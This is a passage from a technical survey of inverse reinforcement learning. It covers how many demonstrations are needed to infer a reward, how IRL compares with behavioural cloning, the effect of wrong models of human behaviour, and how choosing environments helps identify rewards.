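The main theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bounds the squared error of the estimated weights θ̂, with each direction weighted by its curvature. With high probability,

(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ C (θ̂ − θ) is at most of order βd/n

where n is the number of demonstrations, the dynamics are deterministic and the model is *well-specified*, meaning that the person really does behave as the model predicts for some weights θ. With one feature, this reduces to the formula for the coast road. With ten times as many features, the learner needs ten times as many demonstrations for the same total error.

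They also prove that no other method can improve on this rate. Even if the learner already knows that the weights lie in an arbitrarily small region, for some weights in that region the squared error is, at least half the time, no smaller than a constant times βd/n. The constant in their proof is only about 0.00014, so the theorem establishes how the number of demonstrations needed grows, but engineers can't use it to calculate how many to collect.

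Earlier error bounds for IRL shrank only as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, and grew with the square of the task's length. Most of them concerned the *excess risk*, which is how much worse the learned weights fit the person's behaviour than the best possible weights do. The new bound on excess risk shrinks as 1/n, so reducing it to a tenth takes ten times as many demonstrations instead of a hundred times as many. For individual weights, the squared error falls as 1/n, so the error itself falls as 1/√n, and one more decimal place of accuracy still takes a hundred times as many demonstrations.

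The taxi study by Ziebart and colleagues fitted 22 weights to about 1,850 trips. In theory, when d weights are fitted to a large number n of trips, the average log-probability of a trip is about d/(2n) lower under the learned weights than under the best weights. Here that is 22/3,700, or about 0.006, so the learned weights make a typical trip about 0.6% less probable. This estimate assumes deterministic roads and drivers who fit the model. If the estimate is even roughly right, more trips would hardly have improved the predictions, and the 21% of distance on which the predicted and actual routes differed came from variation among drivers or from considerations outside the 22 features.

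The bound holds only once n passes a threshold, which rises as the smallest curvature falls. A general version of the bound has no threshold but has larger constants. If the person does not fit the model, the estimate still approaches the best available weights at the 1/n rate, but more data cannot remove the mismatch between those weights and the person's behaviour.

Randomness in the environment also increases the number of demonstrations needed. When ice stalls the car, the trip's feature totals change for a reason unrelated to what the driver wants, and the learner has to average this out over more trips. The upper and lower bounds may then not match. A different method, which directly maximises the probability of the recorded actions, should avoid the need for these extra demonstrations, but its optimisation problem can have local optima that are not the best solution overall. Schlaginhaufen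 and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method is both statistically optimal and practical to compute in random environments.

### Comparison with behavioural cloning

Engineers sometimes choose behavioural cloning because they think IRL needs too much data. To compare the two, we need to know how many demonstrations cloning needs. The traditional answer is that the number grows with the square of the task's length, H. Suppose a clone errs on a small fraction ε of steps. The probability that it makes at least one mistake during the task is about εH. A mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went, where it can lose the reward for all the remaining steps, up to H points, so the expected loss is of order εH².

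Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this is too pessimistic for a clone trained with the logarithmic loss, which chooses the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. If the expert is deterministic and the learner picks from a finite list of candidate policies that includes the expert's, the reward lost is at most of order

R log(number of candidates)/n

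where R is the largest total reward a task can give. The task's length matters only through R. With up to one point per step, R equals H, so the loss grows in proportion to H and not to its square. The square returns if the learner fits a separate rule for every time step, because each rule then has its own data to learn from and nothing learned at one step helps at another.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by cloning agents in a simulated walking task and the Atari game *Beam Rider*, varying how long the task lasted. For a given number of demonstrations, the clone did not lose a larger share of the total reward on longer tasks, and in *Beam Rider* it lost a slightly smaller share. Experts who act randomly are harder to clone. In the worst case, the loss for these experts falls only as 1/√n, and Foster and colleagues prove that the dependence on H² is unavoidable without further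 conditions.

If a cloned policy is built from d features, the difference between its trips and the expert's shrinks at a rate of d/n. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the same rate for a reward with d features, assuming deterministic dynamics and a correct model. So in the environment where the person gave the demonstrations, IRL with few features needs no more data than cloning with equally few.

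The same paper gives a more general reason to expect this. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and define each action's reward as β times the logarithm of its probability. The policy is then the optimal noisy policy for this reward, because every state has value 0 and the model's action probabilities equal the original ones. Cloning is therefore the same as IRL over rewards of this form. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the connection in the other direction, by first cloning the policy and then computing a reward from the clone. The accuracy of that reward depends on the complexity of the policy being cloned.

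How much data each method needs therefore depends on whether the person's reward or policy is simpler to describe. For the taxi drivers, whose preferences can be described fairly well with 22 weights, IRL should need fewer trips than cloning. A machine operator who presses a button whenever a light turns red follows a simple policy, and cloning it takes only a few examples. Features chosen to describe goals may not be able to express any reward that explains the operator's habit.

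IRL also has the advantage of planning with a model of the environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a 2025 result by Simchowitz and colleagues showing that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the errors of cloning and similar methods grow exponentially with the length of the task in the worst case. IRL avoids this growth if the true reward is among the candidates, because it compares whole trips with the demonstrator's feature averages instead of copying one action at a time. However, its guarantee for the reward lost improves only as 1/√n.

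### Results that count samples of the environment

Some of the large numbers in IRL theory are counts of recorded transitions, not demonstrations. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the learner already has the expert's optimal policy but doesn't know the probability with which each action leads to each next state. The learner estimates these probabilities from recorded transitions, then looks for a reward that makes the policy optimal in the true environment. With |S| states and |A| actions, on the order of |S|² log(|S||A|) samples are enough.

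The number of demonstrations needed also grows as 1/m², where m is the margin by which the expert's actions beat the alternatives, so no finite number is enough when the margin is zero. Suppose the expert always takes an action that leads to the garden 51% of the time and otherwise to the cellar, while the alternative leads to each half the time. The expert evidently prefers the garden, but a learner that estimates the 51% probability as 49% would conclude that the expert prefers the cellar. Ruling out that mistake takes around 10,000 trials of the action.

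This result guarantees that a certain number of samples is enough, but the real need can be far lower. For the flat with two rooms and two actions, with γ = 0.9 and the largest possible margin, the formula gives more than 13 million samples for 95% confidence. A person could learn how the doors work by walking through them once or twice. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) proves that some problems need at least on the order of |S| log |S| samples. Like the first result, this bound is for a learner that estimates the dynamics from observed trajectories.

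Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set the learner a harder task, which is to find the whole set of rewards that fit the expert's policy. Every reward in the true set must lie within ε of one in the estimated set, and the reverse. The learner can ask a simulator what happens after any action in any state at any time step. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, it needs a number of queries of order

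H³|S||A|/ε² × (log(1/δ) + |S|)

or the same with H² if the dynamics do not change over time. They prove that no method can do better in the worst case, and that asking about every state and action equally often is enough, apart from logarithmic factors. For 100 states, four actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, with dynamics that stay the same, their lower bound comes to about 700,000 queries. The main theorems assume that the learner knows the expert's policy, so none of these queries asks the expert for anything.

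These papers' assumptions about the expert help explain their focus on the environment. According to *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier theory on how many samples IRL needs assumed a perfectly rational expert. If such an expert always takes the same action in a given state, the learner can identify that action from a single visit and only has to estimate the dynamics. With a noisy expert, the learner also has to observe many choices in the same state to estimate the action probabilities.

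Other methods need both demonstrations and interaction with the environment. Adversarial imitation learning trains a reward function to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, while the learner practises in the environment to raise its score under that function. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, count the two kinds of data separately. The table shows how the required amount of each grows as the permitted error ε shrinks, leaving out all other factors.

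| Method | Expert demonstrations | Practice episodes | What ε measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, deterministic expert | 1/ε | none | reward lost |
| Cloning, noisy expert | 1/ε² | none | reward lost |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, reward linear in features | 1/ε | none, since the learner knows the environment | difference between the distributions of trips |
| Earlier adversarial methods, general case | 1/ε² | 1/ε² | reward lost |
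| Zhou and colleagues' adversarial method | 1/ε | 1/ε | gap in an objective that includes penalties |

Reducing the error ε from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 10 times as many demonstrations in the rows with 1/ε and 100 times as many in the rows with 1/ε². These rates alone cannot rank the methods, because ε does not measure the same thing in every row, as the last column shows. Zhou and colleagues obtain their faster rate by adding penalties to the objective, and a small gap in that objective does not guarantee an equally small loss of reward.

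### When IRL does need many demonstrations

The favourable rate depends on having few weights. Without features, the learner has to estimate a separate reward for every state, so d equals the number of states, and the taxi study's trips would be far too few.

Rarely visited states increase the number of demonstrations needed. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that if the expert's policy reaches |S| states, each on at least a fraction p of trips, the probability that n trips miss at least one of them is at most |S|(1 − p)ⁿ. With 50 states and p = 1%, it takes 688 trips to bring this bound below 5%. Even then, each state may have been visited only once. If the coast road were available on one trip in a hundred, the 400 choices needed from an undecided driver would take about 40,000 trips.

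Longer tasks can raise or lower the number of demonstrations needed. The curvature of a whole trip is the sum of the contributions from its steps, so a trip that offers the same choice five times provides five times the information. The undecided driver would then need only 80 trips. This benefit requires the weights to stay the same throughout the trip. If every step has its own weights, a task ten times as long has ten times as many weights to learn. Errors can also accumulate over more steps, so the learner may need greater accuracy.

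A neural-network reward doesn't need a list of features because it can compute its own from raw inputs such as camera images, but this also lets it pick up accidental correlations. For example, a morning might have 10,000 irrelevant yes-or-no properties, such as whether a red car is parked outside, each true half the time. Over ten mornings, each property has a 1 in 1,024 chance of exactly matching the commuter's use of the ring road, so about ten of them are expected to match. The demonstrations alone can't rule out that the commuter is responding to one of these. After twenty mornings, the expected number of perfect matches is about 0.01.

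In adversarial imitation the danger is greater, since the reward is trained to distinguish the expert from the learner. If the expert's recordings all come from a sunny week, the reward may depend on brightness. Engineers therefore penalise large rewards, which discourages the network from relying heavily on any one difference. Zhou and colleagues prove that a penalty on the squared reward also adds curvature, which lets their method work with fewer demonstrations. Because the programmer chooses this penalty, the curvature stabilises the estimate without adding evidence about the person.

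More demonstrations are also needed if the learner will use the reward in another environment. The theorem for d features gives little weight to errors in directions of low curvature, because these errors hardly affect behaviour where the person gave the demonstrations. In the city where most fast roads charge tolls, a learner that overestimates the appeal of speed and the dislike of tolls by matching amounts will still predict the commuter's routes well. In a city where the fast roads are free, these errors no longer cancel, and the learner will send the commuter on long detours to reach fast roads. A few trips in the second city would separate the two weights much faster than additional trips in the first. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the learner select the dynamics under which the expert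 gives each demonstration. The paper proves a bound on the number of demonstrations needed for transfer, with a rate that does not depend on how many dynamics there are to choose from.

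## Choosing a model of how the human acts

The error rates in the previous section hold only if the person behaves as the learner assumes. This assumption is the *demonstrator model*, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. IRL inverts this function to infer a reward that would produce the person's policy. If the function is wrong, more demonstrations can make the learner more confident in the wrong reward.

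### One evening under four models

Suppose a person can walk from the office to the gym along the high street, which has a bakery, or along a back street, which doesn't. The person takes the high street, goes into the bakery, and then goes home without visiting the gym.

If the person is optimal, the bakery must be at least as good as the gym, but a noisily rational person might have chosen it by mistake. With β = 1, a noisily rational person goes into the bakery 73% of the time if it is worth 1 more than the gym, and 27% of the time if it is worth 1 less. Seeing the person choose the bakery on one evening therefore favours the bakery being worth more by about 2.7 to 1. Seeing the same choice on ten evenings favours it by about 22,000 to 1, because the model treats each mistake as independent of the others.

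People also make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose the gym is worth 10 and the bakery 4, but the person divides the value of a reward t steps away by 1 + t. This is *hyperbolic discounting*, which gives extra weight to whatever is closest. At the office, the bakery is two steps away and the gym five, so they count for 4/3 ≈ 1.3 and 10/6 ≈ 1.7, and the person sets out for the gym. At the bakery door, the gym is still three steps away, so it counts for 10/4 = 2.5 against the bakery's 4, and the person goes in. The person does this every evening, despite setting out to exercise.

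The person may also have believed, wrongly, that the gym was closed.

| Demonstrator model | Conclusion about the rewards | Street to recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | the bakery is at least as good as the gym | high street |
| Noisily rational | the bakery is probably better, and almost certainly after ten evenings | high street |
| Hyperbolic discounting | the gym may be much better | back street |
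| False belief that the gym is closed | none about the gym | either, after correcting the belief |

The noisy model has two interpretations. One is that the person's unusual choices are mistakes. As Rawat and Rust explain, economists instead assume that the person always chooses the best action but knows things the observer doesn't, such as having a sore knee. Both interpretations give the same formula for the action probabilities, but a helpful program should prevent the unusual choices only if they are mistakes.

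Most methods also assume that the person's policy stays the same over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on uncertain and biased people makes this assumption too, and instead models a person who is still learning. For example, a newcomer to the city might try the bakery once just to find out what it sells.

### How errors in the model affect the reward

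Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the model of how the human acts are harmless when the learner has unlimited data. An error is harmless by their weaker standard if the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true one, and by their stricter standard if both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

The optimal model tolerates no errors, even by the weaker standard. A model in which people choose noisily, but evaluate each action as if they would act optimally afterwards, gives the right optimal policies as long as the person takes the best actions more often than any others, whatever the exact probabilities. The person at the bakery door violates this condition. By the stricter standard, both this model and maximum causal entropy IRL tolerate only a wrong temperature.

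Assuming the wrong temperature only rescales the reward, as Villin and colleagues note. If β is really 2 and the learner assumes 1, every weight comes out half as large as it should. This is harmless unless the learner combines these weights with a reward from another source, such as the known cost of a toll.

None of the standard models can guarantee that the inferred reward gives the right optimal policies if the learner assumes the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics. Suppose a person is equally likely to take a reward now or a larger one ten steps later. If their discount factor is 0.9, the later reward must be 1/0.9¹⁰ ≈ 2.9 times as large, but a learner that assumes 0.99 infers a ratio of 1.1. Suppose the immediate reward then doubles and the later one comes after only two steps. The person prefers to wait, since 2.9 × 0.81 ≈ 2.3 is more than 2. The learner would take the immediate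 reward, since 1.1 × 0.98 ≈ 1.1 is less than 2. Skalse and Abate observe that programmers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

In a follow-up paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied how large the errors in the inferred reward can be. Their measure of the distance between two rewards ignores scale and runs from 0, when the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1. They conclude that very mild errors in the model of the human can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

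For example, suppose a person slightly prefers tea to coffee and chooses it 51% of the time, but a small bias lowers this to 49%. The learner concludes that coffee is better, and the distance between the learned and true rewards is 1. With β = 1, though, the true rewards differ by only 0.04, so this mistake does little harm. Mistakes about rare actions can do more harm. If a person takes an action once in a thousand times, the learner infers that it is 6.9 worse than the alternative. If they take it once in a million times, the learner infers that it is 13.8 worse, even though the two policies are almost identical.

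Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also find small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they constructed these biases adversarially, to do as much damage as possible. Under further assumptions, they prove that the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. One assumption is roughly that the curvature is positive in every direction, and another is that a single reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that the second fails in most real problems, because the reward remains ambiguous even under a correct model. The more optimistic result may apply where a few well-chosen features remove that ambiguity.

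A wrong model often leads to contradictions between situations. If the person books the gym a day ahead but chooses the bakery at the door, no single reward with a constant discount factor explains both choices. A learner that also estimates β may then estimate a very high temperature, treating a regular pattern as randomness. Other signs are prediction errors that stop shrinking as data accumulates, and rewards inferred from two environments that differ by more than chance. But the noisy model fits ten evenings at the bakery well, so a good fit does not show that the model is right.

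### Why behaviour alone cannot determine the model

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner can't infer both the demonstrator model and the reward from the data without further assumptions. They call the model a *planner*, and assume the learner has complete knowledge of the environment and the person's policy. Their argument has four steps.

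1. *Behaviour determines only a pair.* The policy is the result of applying a planner p to a reward R. Any pair with p(R) equal to the policy fits the data perfectly.
2. *Every reward belongs to some pair that fits.* Take the person who always goes to the study and never the kitchen. A rational planner fits if the study is worth 1 and the kitchen 0. An anti-rational planner, which always picks the worst action, fits if the study is worth −1 and the kitchen 0. An indifferent planner, which goes to the study whatever the reward, fits with a reward of zero everywhere.
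3. *The simplest pairs include absurd ones.* Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. Since applying the planner to the reward yields the policy, no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The indifferent pair consists of the policy and a zero, so it is close to the minimum. Another simple pair is a planner that looks only one step ahead, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.
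4. *The sensible pair is more complex.* It has to describe people's actual biases. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would need to include such details.

Armstrong and Mindermann present the fourth step as a conjecture. They note that people disagree about what is rational, so there may be no simple rule for extracting the sensible pair from the policy. But even if the sensible pair were the simplest, its opposite would be almost as simple, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged and adds only a few symbols to the program. A preference for simplicity is therefore not enough to distinguish what a person wants from what they want to avoid.

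A program's length also depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the sensible pair could be the shortest. The proof requires a language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. According to a proof sketch in the appendix, simplicity still doesn't pick out the sensible pair if it is measured by a program's running time as well as its length.

Potential shaping does no harm when planning in the original environment, but this ambiguity can. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that if any reward is possible, then whatever the learner does, its regret will be at least half the maximum under some reward. Watching the person in more environments may not help, because the anti-rational pair can fit their behavior in all of them.

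### Replies, and what they cost

The argument does not establish how much extra information a learner needs. People routinely judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and call these *normative assumptions*.

One option is to assume that people are nearly rational except for certain known biases. Evans and colleagues, for instance, inferred people's preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting. This assumption rules out the anti-rational and indifferent planners from the start. However, the learner can recognise only the biases on its list and may mistake other biases for preferences.

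A second option uses cases where the reward is partly known. Drivers don't want to hit obstacles, and an anti-rational driver would steer towards them, so a few minutes of ordinary driving rule out the anti-rational planner. But a planner that is rational about obstacles and anti-rational about everything else still fits that driving. To rule it out, the learner has to assume that people plan the same way whether or not it knows their reward.

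The learner can also start with a noisily rational planner and adjust it until it fits the behaviour. This can reveal biases that nobody listed, but the result depends on the initial planner, since starting with an anti-rational planner could fit the behaviour equally well.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking at how the person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money, and have calculated that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. Her action is the same in both cases, but her rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a program and its variables meant what their names suggest, the code could show whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. With a human,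 someone would first have to work out what the corresponding brain signals mean.

### Learning the link from examples with known rewards

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) takes the option of known rewards furthest. It trains a neural network to predict the reward of any state from examples of behaviour, using many tasks for which the rewards of sample states are known. The method doesn't require assuming that the demonstrator was trying to maximise anything. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the predictions approach the average reward that the behaviour implies, given the tasks in the training set.

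They tested the method, SRI, on a simulated robot arm, usually with 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states. In the pick-and-place task, the arm has to pick up an object and put it down at a goal. In the demonstrations, the arm only gestured, reaching towards the goal without picking anything up. The researchers inferred a reward from these gestures, trained a robot on it, and measured how much of the initial distance to the goal the robot closed, where 1 is a perfect score. The robot averaged 0.822, compared with 0.903 for a robot trained on the true reward. Behavioural cloning and two adversarial methods scored 0 or below.

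SRI also learned from demonstrators that consistently reached for the wrong place, such as the mirror image of the goal. These demonstrators resemble Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational planner, and the labelled rewards allow the network to interpret their movements correctly. A demonstrator that made the same movement whatever the goal, like Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner, would give the network no information about it.

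This approach needs a large training set, which in the main experiments contains 128,000 demonstrations and 12.8 million labelled states. After training, a new task may need only one demonstration, even a noisy one. The table shows scores for an especially misleading kind of demonstration, in which the arm circles the wrong position.

| Training data | Reaching | Pick-and-place |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280 tasks, 10,000 labels each | 0.93 | 0.78 |
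| 80 tasks, 10,000 labels each | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 80 tasks, 100 labels each | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| True reward | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Most failures came from gaps in the labelled states. The learned reward sometimes had false peaks in states that the labels did not cover, so a robot that explored those states could score well without doing the task. Planning doesn't become easier either, since each pick-and-place robot trained for 10 million steps on the learned reward.

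The simulator supplied the rewards, and scripts produced the gestures. To use SRI with people, someone would have to label rewards for tasks that people demonstrated. The method also assumes that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour. If the people in the training set point at what they want and a new user points at what is in the way, the network will infer the wrong goal.

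### Learning from several imperfect demonstrators

A learner doesn't need a model of how people make mistakes if it has a rough estimate of how much reward those mistakes lose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti et al., 2024) studies one optimal expert together with several weaker ones, each with a known limit on how much reward they lose. Suppose the optimal driver takes the ring road, and a weaker driver takes the coast road, losing at most 0.2 in reward. The optimal driver's choice shows that the ring road is at least as good, and the weaker driver's choice adds that it is better by at most 0.2. The optimal driver's choice alone could not establish that upper limit.

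The second driver's demonstrations help only if they differ from the first driver's and are nearly as good. If both drivers take the ring road, or the limit is very loose, the set of possible rewards stays the same. Weaker experts also require more data. If they rarely take some actions, the number of samples needed to estimate the set can grow at least in inverse proportion to the probability of those actions.

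Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the optimal expert. For each demonstrator k they require that

(best possible total under R) − (demonstrator k's total under R) ≤ εₖ

where εₖ is the declared limit on that person's loss. They keep only the rewards that satisfy this for every demonstrator, so an additional demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

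The feasible-set method differs from fitting one noisy model to everyone's data. Suppose one good driver takes the ring road 99% of the time and 20 novices always drive through the town centre. If rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1, maximum entropy IRL with β = 1 assigns all the reward to the town centre, because most drivers go there. In the feasible-set method, a limit of 0.01 for the good driver and 1 for the novices implies that the town centre is better by at most about 0.01. Assuming a higher temperature for the novices doesn't fix maximum entropy IRL, because enough novices would still outweigh the good driver.

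A constant reward still satisfies all these limits. Kim and colleagues offer three ways to exclude such degenerate rewards:

- Choose the reward that maximises the gap between the demonstrators' average total and that of a poor baseline, such as acting at random. A constant reward gives a gap of zero.
- Require every action that no demonstrator took to be worse than the best one by some margin. This also penalises a good shortcut that nobody happened to try.
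- Add known differences between demonstrators, for example that one outperforms another by at least 0.1.

The test of the first approach used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, and each demonstrator knew how to use only some of them. The table shows the gap between the highest possible score under the learned reward and the score that the truly optimal behaviour gets under it, so lower is better.

| What the demonstrators know | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
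|---|---|---|---|
| Each new one knows one more portal | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Extra data hardly helped maximum entropy IRL when each demonstrator knew a different portal, and this is one sign of a wrong model of the human. Kim and colleagues found a similar difference between methods when they trained a small language model on demonstrations of arithmetic tools. There were up to five demonstrators, and each could use only one tool correctly. The feasible-set method ranked the correct answer above a slightly wrong one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy and 50% for a constant reward.

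These comparisons favour a method that is given limits on the demonstrators' losses, but in practice nobody may know those limits. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. Limits that are too tight can exclude the true reward. The method also depends on the demonstrators having different gaps in their knowledge. If none of the 20 drivers has heard of a new tunnel, their trips provide no evidence that it is worth using.

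## Choosing the environments in which to ask for demonstrations

A single demonstration in the corridor with the extra door can show what any number in the old corridor could not, which is whether the person's reward is R, which counts only the goal, or R′, which also counts reaching s₁. Under R, the door is worth 1 and walking is worth 0.9, so an optimal person takes the door. Under R′, the door is worth only 0.5, so an optimal person walks.

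A noisy person provides weaker evidence. With β = 0.1, a single choice of the door favours R by about 40 to 1. With β = 1, the learner needs roughly a hundred demonstrations to reach odds of 20 to 1.

A new environment helps only if the person would behave differently in it under the competing rewards. Adding another dead end at the start would not help distinguish R from R′. Even adding the door gives only a bound, since an optimal person who takes it shows that Φ(s₁) is at most 0.1. The learner therefore has to decide which changes to make, and how many.

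### Designing environments freely

Amin and Singh worked out how few environments are enough to infer the reward if the learner can choose any dynamics. For their two-stage method, they assume that the person acts optimally, that the reward depends only on the state, and that the learner sees the person's whole policy in each environment.

1. *Find the best and worst states.* The learner pairs up the states. In each state, one action stays put and the other moves to the partner state, so the person's choice shows which of the two is better. A single environment tests all the pairs at once and eliminates half the candidates. With d states, about log₂ d environments find the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst.
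2. *Place the other states between them.* In every remaining state, one action stays there forever. The other is a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the person gambles at α = 0.5, the state's reward is at most halfway between the worst and the best, and the learner tries α = 0.75 next. Each environment halves the uncertainty about every state at the same time.

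If rewards are scaled so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has 1, this method finds every reward to within ε using on the order of log(d/ε) environments, where d is the number of states. For 16 states and an error of 0.01, it takes about 15 environments: four to find the best state, four to find the worst and seven for the gambles.

Those are 15 whole policies, which take far more than 15 demonstrations to show. In the second stage, a recorded trajectory shows only one informative choice, because the person stays in the same state forever after making it. The learner would therefore need a separate demonstration from each starting state, or about 130 in all. The number of demonstrations grows at least in proportion to the number of states, even though the number of environments grows only logarithmically.

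Few experimenters can choose freely where every action leads, so Amin and Singh also consider a restricted choice, such as mazes in which the learner can only move the walls. Moving the walls changes the distances between squares, which lets the learner compare the squares' rewards. In one example, the agent prefers square y, four steps away, to square x, eleven steps away. If γ is 0.9 and the agent stays where it arrives, y must be worth at least 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 times as much as x.

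For such cases they propose a greedy rule. In each round, the learner picks the environment whose least informative possible result would rule out the largest volume of candidate rewards. They tested the rule on the 10 × 10 mazes, where learning from a single maze had left an error of more than 5 on a square and the best square was worth 10. After 25 mazes, the greedy rule had reduced the error to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random methods. The greedy rule reached 0.97 after 16 mazes. Here too, the learner saw the whole policy in every maze.

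### Adding known rewards

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a person whose unknown reward stays the same across many tasks, each of which adds its own known reward. For example, a driver may care about courtesy on every trip, while one trip adds a known reward for parking.

If the learner can choose the known rewards, it doesn't need to change the dynamics. Suppose that in every state the person can either stay or move to a reference state whose reward is 0. If the learner adds −0.3 to a state's reward and the person still stays there, the state's own reward must be at least 0.3. By adjusting these amounts, the learner can find every reward to within ε using on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations, however many states there are. Because it compares the unknown rewards with known amounts, it also learns their scale. Each demonstration again shows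 how often the optimal policy visits each state, which is more information than a single trajectory provides.

Usually the learner can't choose its tasks. The same task might come up every day, so the learner isn't guaranteed to identify the reward, but Amin and colleagues show that it can limit its mistakes. Their learner keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards and plans using the reward at its centre. If the resulting policy is worse than optimal by more than ε, the person demonstrates a better one. Any reward consistent with the demonstration must rank it at least as high as the learner's policy, which rules out half the ellipsoid. The learner then draws the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half.

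With d unknown rewards between −1 and 1 and a permitted loss of ε per step, the learner makes at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes. For ten rewards and ε = 0.1, the limit is 1,065 mistakes, even if the tasks continue forever and an adversary selects them. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes.

In a version that uses sampled trajectories, the limit on the learner's mistakes is about 1/ε² times as large. The person starts each demonstration from the state where the learner went wrong, because a demonstration from the usual starting point might never reach that state.

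### When two environments are enough

Two environments can be enough to infer the rewards of a noisily rational demonstrator. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the learner knows the temperature, the dynamics and the person's whole policy in both environments. As in the corridor, the policy in one environment leaves one number per state unknown, the state's potential. With n states and k actions, the policy in a second environment supplies n(k − 1) more numbers about the same rewards.

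Whether these numbers add information depends on the dynamics. How much a potential changes the reward for an action depends on where that action leads. A change to the reward therefore cannot be detected in either environment only if some potential produces it under the first dynamics and some potential, perhaps a different one, produces it under the second. If only constant changes meet this condition, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant.

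Changing the discount factor can have the same effect. In the original corridor, a person with γ = 0.9 and β = 1 goes from s₀ to s₁ about 77% of the time under both R and R′, according to the maximum-entropy model. A less patient person, with γ = 0.5, goes there 66% of the time under R and 70% under R′. This person gives less weight to what happens after s₁, so it matters whether the reward comes at s₁ or at the goal.

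It would take around 450 observations of the impatient person to tell 66% from 70% with reasonable confidence. Cao and colleagues point out that if two environments are nearly equivalent in this respect, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Their theorem shows when two environments are enough if the policies are known perfectly, but not how many demonstrations are needed to learn them.

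Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, they place I − γ₁T₁ₐ beside I − γ₂T₂ₐ, where T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ are the tables of transition probabilities in the two environments and γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors. They then stack the results for all actions into one matrix. Two noisy experts with the same reward determine it up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The matrix contains only dynamics and discount factors, so an engineer can run the test before asking anyone for a demonstration. If the dynamics are estimated, however, small errors can make an uninformative pair of environments appear to pass.

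In a grid of 100 squares where moves sometimes go astray, two environments with different error rates passed the test. A single environment with two discount factors also passed.

Demonstrations from any number of experts can't show how much a person values a part of the state that changes by itself, such as the weather. But this ambiguity may be harmless. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward learned from several environments is guaranteed to give an optimal policy in a new environment if and only if watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. In a grid with changing winds, experts under four wind patterns provided all the information that more experts could have. The learned reward was still ambiguous, but it produced the optimal policy under a new wind pattern.

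Known features can remove even this kind of ambiguity. One model of company investment had 400 states, and part of each state was a productivity level that the company could not influence. Two experts were not enough to identify an unrestricted reward in this model. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, such as sales and the cost of investment, the same two experts were enough to determine all three weights exactly.

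### Looking for the environment where the current reward does worst

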